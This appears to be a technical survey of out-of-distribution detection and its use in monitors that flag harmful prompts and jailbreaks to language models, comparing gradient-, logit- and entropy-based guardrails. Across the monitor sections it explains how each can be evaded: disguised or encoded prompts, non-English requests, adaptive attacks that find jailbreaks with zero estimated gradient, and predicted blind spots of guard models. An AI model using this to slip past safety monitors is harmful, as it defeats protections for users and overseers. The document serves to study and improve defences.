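Li and colleagues used outlier exposure, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outlier images. The classifier became better at detecting most of the OOD sets with new classes, but it did not improve on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on familiar subjects with a changed appearance, because it had learned to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

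Another remedy is to add an "other" class. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and how much they disagree can be used to estimate uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that the models should come to agree as they are trained on more reference data, even though OOD inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single model. Only the last layer varied, so this is weaker evidence about full ensembles, whose members may learn different features.

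Combining a feature score with a logit score helped on Textures for some networks but brought no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Modelling the reference data more accurately doesn't necessarily help either. The Mahalanobis distance relies on an estimate of how features vary together. In one experiment, gradually replacing this estimate with a crude one that treats all directions alike made the model fit ImageNet less well but detect OOD images better.

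Their example, in which each input is a single number, shows how this can happen. Reference inputs have a mean of 0, OOD inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.92, but nobody could know to do that from the reference data.

Scale helped more than most remedies. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 80% with a standard ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of web images. But even with that network, the oracle still had an error of over 5%, and the best detector did worse.

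### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Accepting the SNLI sentences counts as a failure in these tests. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may well label most of the sentences correctly, and a monitor that rejected them would discard good answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should reject the inputs a model gets wrong, whatever distribution they come from. They define the scope of a model $f$ as

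$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. All other inputs are out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor would reject exactly those.

Whether the classifier is correct is also a less vague criterion than whether the image is OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. No single step marks the point where the images become OOD, but it is usually clear whether the classifier labelled an image correctly.

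They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, to test how safe it would make a system. They ran 54 tests with new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. In at least half of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

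The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how many inputs are new. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes 700 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%.

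Real monitors also rank differently under the two criteria. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of the classifiers' errors but did not have the same lead in catching OOD inputs. When the researchers left misclassified training images out of the boxes, it caught 77% of the errors instead of 75%.

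Krumpl and colleagues found a more extreme disagreement in the results of GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the activations in many layers. GRAM separated ImageNet pictures from OOD pictures with an AUROC of 0.90, whether or not the classifier had labelled the ImageNet pictures correctly. But it scored only 0.50 at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, the same as random guessing. MSP scored 0.85 on that task, but its AUROC for OOD detection fell from 0.91 against correctly labelled ImageNet pictures to 0.68 against mislabelled ones.

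A later paper on aircraft landing systems, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), uses a similar term in a different sense. It defines an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on. The image may look valid and the output may be confident, so an input check and a confidence score might both miss it.

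### When an imperfect proxy helps

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that nobody can list every failure in advance, so an imperfect warning is better than none. Guérin and colleagues need labelled errors only to test a monitor, but such a test can include only the failures its designers thought of.

The runway experiments by Dario and colleagues support this reply in part. Their OOD monitor checked four simple properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Their out-of-model-scope monitor checked the runway detector's internal features. All the figures below are percentages of all images in the test:

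| Images | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: false alarms | Scope monitor: errors caught | Scope monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Brightened, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the OOD monitor raised more than twice as many false alarms as the scope monitor. On brightened and noisy images, the scope monitor missed most of the errors, while the OOD monitor caught nearly all of them by rejecting almost every image. That may be sensible when a camera is faulty, but it would be a serious problem if such images were common. An OOD monitor can catch unanticipated failures only if they change something it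 measures. This one hardly responded to frosted blur, rejecting 19.4% of blurred images compared with 19.1% of ordinary ones.

A monitor's threshold is also harder to set without examples of the failure it should catch. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 image monitors on nine threats each, including new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The monitors worked best when the researchers set the threshold using examples of the threat being tested. Using examples of the other eight threats instead was worse than using familiar images alone on one of two overall measures, and made no significant difference on the other.

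Using an OOD score alongside a separate check for errors may work better than either alone. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accepted a classifier's answer only if it passed both an OOD threshold and an MSP threshold. The gains were clear for far-OOD images but marginal for near-OOD ones. Much of the comparison used the best possible pair of thresholds for each test, which guarantees that two scores do at least as well as one.

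A fairer test applied thresholds chosen on one OOD dataset to another. F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of familiar images correctly accepted, was 26.0% with the OOD score and MSP together, 24.9% with the OOD score alone and 24.4% with MSP alone. The best thresholds for the new dataset would have given 31.9%.

### Predicted blind spots in prompt monitors

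An error is a wrong verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" when the monitor is attached to a guard model, but it might be a harmful answer when the monitor is attached to the assistant itself. In the second case, a dangerous request that the assistant reliably refuses would be within the assistant's scope. The predictions below concern guard models and are extrapolations, since none of the experiments above used harmful prompts.

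| Experimental result | Prediction for a prompt monitor |
|---|---|
| Dogs had nearly the same features as cats. | If a guard model's training data lacks examples of stalking, it may represent a request to read a partner's messages much like a request for phone support. Scores based on those features will then miss it. |
| The best features for one OOD set were poor for others. | Choosing features that reveal Base64 attacks will make a distance score worse at catching some other attacks, such as role-play. |
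| Pictures with several correct labels had uncertain predictions. | Logit scores will raise false alarms on harmless questions near the boundary, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, even if the training data contains many of them. |
| Networks labelled striped textures confidently. | Some harmful requests framed as fiction or homework will receive a confident verdict of "safe", and logit scores will let them through. |
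| An "other" class of cups and skyscrapers caught bottles but not hamsters. | A monitor trained on encoded jailbreaks will catch similar encodings but miss persuasion in fluent English. |
| Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images. | Training a guard model to be unsure about strange prompts will make its verdicts less accurate on translated or misspelt ones. |
| More training data made Bayesian uncertainty less useful. | Guard models trained on the same large dataset will share many mistakes, so disagreement between them will not reveal those mistakes. |
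| The largest network still missed OOD images. | Larger guard models will miss fewer attacks, but they will improve least on harmful prompts that differ from harmless ones by a word or two. |
| A perfect OOD detector missed errors on familiar images and rejected altered images that the classifier got right. | Even a perfect OOD detector will pass ordinary-looking harmful prompts that the guard model misjudges, and block odd but harmless ones that it would judge correctly. |
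| The runway monitor hardly responded to frosted blur. | A monitor that checks surface properties, such as length or unusual characters, will miss attacks that leave those properties unchanged. |

The prediction about missing features is among the least certain. The network that confused dogs with cats had learned from only three classes of images, whereas a guard model usually starts from a language model pretrained on text about both stalking and phone support. Training it to give verdicts might preserve or discard the distinction between those two topics.

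Developers could use their own version of the oracle to test whether the problem lies in the score or the features. They would leave one category of harm out of the guard model's training, then train a linear classifier on the guard model's features to separate that category from harmless prompts. If the classifier succeeds and the OOD score fails, the features contain the necessary information but the score doesn't use it properly. If both fail, a different score computed from the same features is unlikely to help much. Feng and colleagues' tests on failures held out of training provide more direct evidence on several of the other predictions.

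## Gradient methods tested on harmful prompts

Since 2024, researchers have built several monitors that use a language model's gradients to detect harmful prompts. Most of them work differently from GradNorm, despite their similar names. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient and needs no examples of harm, whereas GradSafe, on which most of the later monitors build, compares a gradient's direction with those of known harmful prompts.

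### How GradSafe works

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that if a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, getting it to answer one with "Sure" would mean undoing some of that training. The gradient for the reply "Sure" shows which weights would have to change, and in which direction. Harmful prompts should therefore produce gradients that are similar to each other, even when their subjects differ, and different from those of harmless prompts.

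The method needs a short preparation:

1. Choose two unsafe and two safe prompts. The unsafe ones were a request for fake news about China and a role-play jailbreak. The safe ones asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
2. Pair each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculate the loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to that reply. A backward pass then gives the gradient for every weight.
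3. Cut the gradients into slices, one for each row and column of the model's weight matrices. The version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights has about 2.5 million slices.
4. Average the two unsafe prompts' gradients in each slice. This average is the unsafe reference.
5. Measure how closely each prompt's gradient matches the reference in each slice. Keep the slice if the unsafe prompts' average similarity is more than 1 higher than the safe prompts'.

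The measure is cosine similarity, which for two gradients $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Since it cannot exceed 1, a gap of more than 1 between the unsafe and safe prompts' averages is possible only if the safe average is negative. GradSafe therefore keeps only slices in which the safe prompts' gradients point, on average, away from the unsafe reference gradient. About 200,000 slices, or 8%, have a gap this large.

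To score a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", calculates the gradient and averages its cosine similarity to the reference over the selected slices. It flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two datasets. The test half of ToxicChat contains 366 unsafe and 4,717 safe prompts from real users. XSTest, designed to reveal over-refusal, contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Many of its safe prompts sound alarming or have an innocent double meaning, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke.

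The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the data, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat and 0.44 for XSTest. F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold.

| Method | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 |
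|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4, asked if the prompt is safe | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2, asked if the prompt is safe | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. At the time it was striking that GradSafe, with four example prompts, did better than Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on about 10,000 prompts and responses. GradSafe still wrongly flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (13%), though it caught 190 of the 200 unsafe ones.

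Further tests support the explanation based on safety training. GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574 when it used the version of Llama-2 that Meta had not trained to refuse. With the safety-trained version, changing the reply from "Sure" to "I'm sorry" lowered the AUPRC only slightly, to 0.914, but changing it to the neutral "I" lowered it to 0.687.

GradSafe therefore depends on what the protected model has learned to refuse. It should work poorly when the model is weakly trained or when a prompt hides its meaning so well that the model does not treat it as harmful.

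### GradCoo and the sign of the gradient

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) objected in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity is too sensitive to the signs of gradient components, a problem they call directional bias. For example, if the unsafe reference is (3, −1) and a new prompt's gradient is (−3, 1), both have their largest magnitude at the first weight, but their cosine similarity is −1.

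Their method, GradCoo, divides the gradients in each part of the model by their standard deviation and takes absolute values. It then multiplies the new prompt's gradient by a safe and an unsafe reference, weight by weight, and adds up the products. If the totals are $s_s$ and $s_u$, the score for that part of the model is

$$s = \frac{s_u}{s_u + s_s}$$

The prompt's score is the average over all parts. With the same model and four example prompts as GradSafe, GradCoo raised AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat and from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest.

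When Yang and colleagues left out the absolute values, GradCoo's AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.575. They take this as evidence of directional bias, but GradSafe keeps the signs and reached 0.936. A likelier explanation is that signed totals can be negative or cancel out, which makes the ratio meaningless. GradCoo's small gain over GradSafe is better evidence of directional bias, but it could come from the added safe reference instead of the removal of signs.

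### SafeQuant and learning from labelled prompts

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) discards the exact values of the gradients as well as their signs. It also uses the reply "Sure", but takes gradients only from the model's last five blocks. For each neuron, it marks the 200 connections with the largest gradients as 1 and the rest as 0. It compresses the resulting pattern by grouping similar rows, then passes it to a support vector machine trained on labelled safe and unsafe prompts.

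They also tried a simpler version that kept the gradient values of 200 randomly chosen connections. The table gives F1, using Llama-2 for the first two datasets and Llama-3 for the others:

| Dataset | GradSafe | SafeQuant, random connections | SafeQuant, largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
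| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The WildJailbreak prompts here try to persuade the model, while WordGame prompts replace harmful words with innocent ones that the model has to decode. GradSafe caught only 14% of the harmful WordGame prompts, as expected if the disguise keeps the model from treating them as harmful.

Even with randomly chosen connections, SafeQuant beat GradSafe on every dataset except XSTest, so much of its advantage seems to come from labelled training data. On WildJailbreak, choosing the largest gradients added almost nothing.

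For WordGame and WildJailbreak, Padakandla and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, so the training data already included the attack's format. They also left out each of six harm categories in turn when training on WordGame, and accuracy on the missing category ranged from 86% to 97%. This shows that the classifier can classify prompts on new subjects in a familiar format, which is easier than detecting a new kind of attack.

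### A second anchor, "Sorry"

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, returned to GradSafe's cosine similarity but used two replies, "Sure" and "Sorry", as anchors. The method calculates a score with each anchor and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It uses ten safe and ten unsafe example prompts. It starts the model's answer to any flagged prompt with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't".

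The paper's abstract reports 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe. Converting its percentages into numbers of prompts gives a more mixed result:

| Error | GradSafe | Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest: safe prompts flagged, of 250 | 32 | 15 |
| XSTest: unsafe prompts missed, of 200 | 10 | 18 |
| ToxicChat: safe prompts flagged, of 4,717 | 79 | 129 |
| ToxicChat: unsafe prompts missed, of 366 | 123 | 100 |

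The method raised fewer false alarms only on XSTest, where it also missed more unsafe prompts. On ToxicChat, it caught more unsafe prompts but raised 63% more false alarms. Changing GradSafe's threshold could produce similar trade-offs, so these results do not show that the second anchor separates safe from unsafe prompts better.

Chiniya and colleagues credit the second anchor with catching requests that GradSafe missed, such as "How do I whittle a knife so I can kill my sister?" But requiring a second score to be high can't increase the number of prompts flagged, so the extra detections must come from other changes, such as the larger set of examples or a different threshold for "Sure".

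Both methods also flagged harmless questions about whittling a knife, shooting a bow and arrow, and getting scissors. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding similar questions to the safe examples. This may help less than they hope, because changing the safe examples hardly affected GradSafe in Xie and colleagues' tests. However, none of the examples in those tests sounded alarming.

### Gradient Cuff and the size of a gradient

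*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) introduces a monitor that uses the size of a gradient and needs no harmful examples. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The method defines the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse.

Gradient Cuff estimates how likely the model is to refuse a prompt by generating ten replies and searching them for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". If more than half are refusals, it blocks the prompt.

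Otherwise, it tests how easily the model's behaviour changes. It adds the same small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt, generates ten more replies and counts the refusals again. It repeats this with ten different vectors and combines the results into an estimated gradient:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Here $f$ is the share of replies that are not refusals, $u_i$ is a random vector and $\mu$ is 0.02. If the model answers eight times out of ten before a change and five times out of ten after it, the fraction is −0.3/0.02, or −15. Gradient Cuff has to estimate the gradient this way because it identifies refusals by searching for phrases, and that search has no derivative.

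Gradient Cuff blocks the prompt if the norm of $g$ exceeds a threshold. The developers set this threshold using harmless prompts, so that the monitor would refuse at most 5% of them.

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful instructions. The shares refused include the model's own refusals:

| Version | Llama-2: jailbreaks refused | Llama-2: harmless refused | Vicuna: jailbreaks refused | Vicuna: harmless refused |
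|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| With gradient norm, strict limit on false alarms | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| With gradient norm, usual limit | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

Using the gradient norm caught many more jailbreaks with almost no extra false alarms under the strict limit. But the norm may measure more than the slope of the refusal loss. Each estimate uses only ten replies, so the number of refusals varies by chance whenever the model refuses some of the time. A large norm can therefore reflect inconsistent refusals as well as sensitivity to small changes.

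A jailbreak that works every time, even after the random changes, has an estimated norm of zero, so it passes. An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for such prompts. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the share refused fell from 69% to 36% on Vicuna but did not fall on Llama-2.

### What GradNorm's results can tell us

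| Method | Loss | What it uses from the gradient | Labelled unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Divergence from a uniform output | Size | None |
| GradSafe | Loss for "Sure" | Direction | 2 |
| GradCoo | Loss for "Sure" | Relative sizes, without signs | 2 |
| SafeQuant | Loss for "Sure" | Positions of the largest values | Hundreds |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Losses for "Sure" and "Sorry" | Direction | 10 |
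| Gradient Cuff | Estimated chance of not refusing | Size | None |

GradNorm uses the length of a gradient, while GradSafe uses its direction. Doubling every value in a gradient doubles GradNorm's score but leaves GradSafe's unchanged, because cosine similarity divides by the length. GradNorm's good results on wildlife photographs and poor results on CIFAR-10 are therefore not evidence of whether GradSafe works.

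Gradient Cuff also uses the size of the gradient, but it treats a large gradient as suspicious, whereas GradNorm treats a small one as unusual. Gradient Cuff measures sensitivity to changes in the prompt's embedding, not to changes in the weights as GradNorm does.

GradSafe and its successors measure how similar a prompt is to known harmful prompts. An unusual but harmless prompt need not resemble those, so these methods don't support the idea that harmful prompts are OOD either. Gradient Cuff needs no harmful examples, but it relies on the model's learned refusals, not on how unusual the prompt is.

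One lesson from GradNorm does carry over. Igoe and colleagues found that simpler quantities could explain its success, and the same may be true of GradSafe. For the last layer, the gradient of the loss for "Sure" is the same as GradNorm's, except that a target $y_c$ replaces $1/C$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ic}} = h_i \,(p_c - y_c)$$

The target is 1 for "Sure" and 0 for every other token. Writing $h$, $p$ and $y$ for the full lists of features, probabilities and targets, the cosine similarity between two prompts' last-layer gradients is

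$$\cos(h, h') \times \cos(p - y,\; p' - y)$$

A developer could calculate both factors from the model's ordinary output and features, without a backward pass. GradSafe also uses earlier layers, where the formula is more complicated, so its gradients may contain more information. A fair test would compare GradSafe with a detector that uses the same four examples but only features and probabilities. Hu and colleagues ran a similar control for Gradient Cuff when they tested it without the gradient norm.

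### Independent comparisons

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested GradSafe and Gradient Cuff alongside other guardrails. They used nine attacks, including machine-written jailbreaks, requests in Bengali and conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several messages. The table gives averages over the nine attacks:

| Guardrail | Llama-3: attacks let through | Llama-3: harmful answers | Vicuna: attacks let through | Vicuna: harmful answers |
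|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 64.9% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% | 99.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama Guard, applied to prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 36.1% | 15.0% | 37.2% | 19.9% |

SelfDefend asks a language model to work out the purpose of a request before judging it. It performed almost as well with Vicuna as with Llama-3, whereas both gradient methods did much worse with Vicuna. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which fits GradSafe's failure on the version of Llama-2 without safety training. The threshold may also partly explain the drop, since one that suits one model can be far too high for another.

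GradSafe barely reduced harmful answers, even with Llama-3. The model would probably have refused many of the attacks that GradSafe blocked. Its results also varied greatly by attack. GradSafe let through 4% of jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, 77% of those from GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters, and 92% of requests in Bengali.

Gradient Cuff's better protection came with more false alarms. It wrongly flagged 8.3% of 805 ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset, the highest rate of any guardrail tested. It also flagged more prompts than GradSafe on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound toxic.

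Padakandla and colleagues found a similar loss on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Llama-3 answered 54.1% correctly on its own, 42.6% with GradSafe and 35.0% with Gradient Cuff. If blocked questions explain the difference, GradSafe blocked about a fifth of the questions Llama-3 would have answered correctly, and Gradient Cuff blocked about a third. SafeQuant left the score at 54.1%, but its developers ran this comparison and may not have tuned the other methods as carefully.

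### Computing cost

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and it also needs memory for the gradients. Storing a two-byte gradient for each of 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, as much as the model itself, although a monitor can save space by keeping only selected slices. Wang and colleagues found that GradSafe generally added less than half a second per prompt but used more memory than several guardrails that run a separate language model.

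SafeQuant's developers accept that it may be slower than GradSafe because it has to compress the gradients after calculating them. Chiniya and colleagues report a much smaller delay for Gradient-Controlled Decoding, with the first word of the reply arriving only 13 to 18 milliseconds later. The model took 80 to 101 milliseconds to produce its first word without the monitor, so the added delay is surprisingly short for a method that needs gradients for two replies.

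Gradient Cuff avoids the backward pass but generates up to 110 replies, ten for the original prompt and ten for each of the ten altered versions. Generating many replies at once kept the average time with Vicuna to 4.59 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds without a monitor, and raised memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Prompts that fail the initial refusal count require less computation because the monitor stops after ten replies.

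All these methods need access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't apply them to a closed model such as GPT-4. Monitors that read a model's hidden states have the same limitation, but they can avoid the backward pass and the repeated replies. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one that tracks how the relation between a prompt's representation and those of neighbouring prompts changes from layer to layer. The method assumes that a jailbreak moves the model from refusal towards compliance across the layers, so the jailbreak's path should differ from those of harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. Harmless questions with alarming words are a demanding test of that assumption, because they too may resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others.

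## Logit and energy scores tested on harmful prompts

Monitors that use only logits don't need gradients or repeated replies, because a model calculates its logits whenever it processes a prompt. Some closed models return the probabilities of their output tokens, so outside developers can apply certain logit scores to those models. But the same formula can measure different things, depending on which model produces the logits and what that model is predicting.

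### Where the logits come from

A two-class guard model's confidence is in its verdict on the prompt, while the confidence of the chat model that answers the user is in the wording of its reply, because it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. A request for a poem about rain is harmless, but the poem could begin in many ways, so no first token gets a high probability. After a plain request for bomb-making instructions, the token "I" may get a probability close to 1, because refusals often start with "I cannot". The energy is low if any tokens have high logits, whether they would begin an answer or a refusal.

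A developer can also instruct a model to rate the prompt and then read only the logits of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the numbers from 0 to 100. The rating then depends on which answers are most probable, which MSP doesn't show. Equally confident ratings of 5 and 95 have the same MSP but opposite meanings. The energy of the number tokens would partly reflect how likely the model was to reply with a number at all.

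### Confidence in the first token

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* introduces Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which uses the chat model's own logits:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt.
2. Divide the logits for the first token of the reply by a temperature chosen on training data.
3. Convert the results to probabilities, and flag the prompt if the highest one is below a threshold.

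The temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. In the paper's example, one prompt produces logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another produces 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The order cannot reverse in a two-class guard model, because MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a higher temperature shrinks every gap by the same factor.

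Besides the hypothesis that jailbreaks are OOD, the paper suggests that they draw the model's attention away from the added instruction, and that a safety-trained model may still lean towards refusing, which would split the probability between tokens such as "Sure" and "I". If the last explanation is right, FJD relies on what the model has learned to refuse, as Gradient Cuff does, rather than on how unusual the prompt is.

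The main tests used the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attacks were AutoDAN, Cipher (which has the model communicate in code) and 28 handwritten jailbreaks. The harmless prompts came from conversations, reasoning problems and language exercises. This table gives some of the AUROCs:

| Attack and score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
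| AutoDAN: perplexity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| AutoDAN: GradSafe | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| AutoDAN: first-token confidence without the instruction | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| AutoDAN: FJD | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cipher: perplexity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cipher: GradSafe | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cipher: first-token confidence without the instruction | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Cipher: FJD | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

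Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the prompt. FJD beat perplexity in every column. It also beat SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in ten copies of each prompt and combines the replies.

Without the added instruction, the score ranked AutoDAN jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the wrong order on both Vicuna models, which were more confident about the jailbreaks. A likely reason is that AutoDAN prompts can dictate how the reply should begin. The paper's sample includes an instruction to start with "Sure, here is how to", and a model that follows it will assign a high probability to one first token.

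The instruction corrected most of this. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the AUROC for AutoDAN from 0.16 to 0.79, and temperature scaling then added only 0.01. On Llama-2-7B, even "Let's think step by step" worked about as well as a request to promote safety.

Perplexity's AUROC of 0.01 on Cipher means that nearly all Cipher prompts were easier to predict than the harmless ones, which is a problem for the idea that jailbreaks are generally OOD. The paper attributes this result to the Cipher prompts' fixed format and worked examples. A detector that only flags high perplexity would have accepted almost all of them, but a typicality test might have caught them because it also flags text that is too predictable.

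On GCG attacks, which use strings of gibberish, perplexity instead outperformed FJD, with an AUROC of 0.99 compared with 0.73 on Vicuna-7B. Perplexity is therefore good at detecting strange strings, while FJD is more useful for attacks in readable language.

A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors. With Vicuna-7B, one threshold caught 68% of AutoDAN prompts but also flagged 23% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts also lacked the long templates and role-play instructions found in many of the attacks. Testing FJD on harmless requests placed inside the same templates would show whether it responds to the harmful content or to the template.

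A variant called FJD-LI replaces the written instruction with one learned from harmless prompts and jailbreaks. Training is a form of outlier exposure, pushing the first-token probabilities towards a uniform distribution for jailbreaks and towards a single token for harmless prompts. Training on GCG and AutoDAN raised the AUROC on Vicuna-7B from 0.80 to nearly 1 for AutoDAN, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for Cipher, which was not in the training data.

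FJD adds little time, taking 396 seconds for a set of prompts that took 394 seconds without a monitor. It also worked through ChatGPT-3.5's interface, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for jailbreaks developed on other models. But an attacker with full access to Vicuna-7B and the detector reduced the AUROC to 0.48, no better than guessing. Attacks optimised against FJD on other models transferred poorly, leaving AUROCs of about 0.9.

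### Entropy over ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use the first ten tokens of the reply instead of just one. They describe their system, SENTRY, as a specialised form of OOD detection. They expect a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one, but unsure when a jailbreak leads it to answer something it was trained to refuse.

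SENTRY calculates

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \,(-\log p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token and $w_i$ is its importance. To find the importance, SENTRY removes the token and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. If a reply had only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75, its score would be 0.93.

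This score uses only the probability of each token the model produced, although the paper calls it entropy. The model always produced its most likely token in these experiments, so the score is a weighted average of $-\log \text{MSP}$.

The first test had 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks made from harmful requests. The scores below are averages of the middle half of each group. A search for refusal phrases determined whether the model had answered, though this was less reliable for Mistral and Vicuna:

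| Model | Harmless: score | Plain harmful: score | Jailbreak: score | Plain harmful: answered | Jailbreak: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

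Jailbreaks scored much higher than harmless prompts on the first three models. On Vicuna they scored slightly lower, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to the model's weak safety training. The researchers could not test the method properly on Falcon3 because none of the jailbreaks worked.

Mistral and the DeepSeek model answered most of the plain harmful requests, yet these requests scored only slightly higher than harmless prompts. SENTRY is not designed to catch such requests, but the results show that a model can give a harmful answer with little uncertainty about its words.

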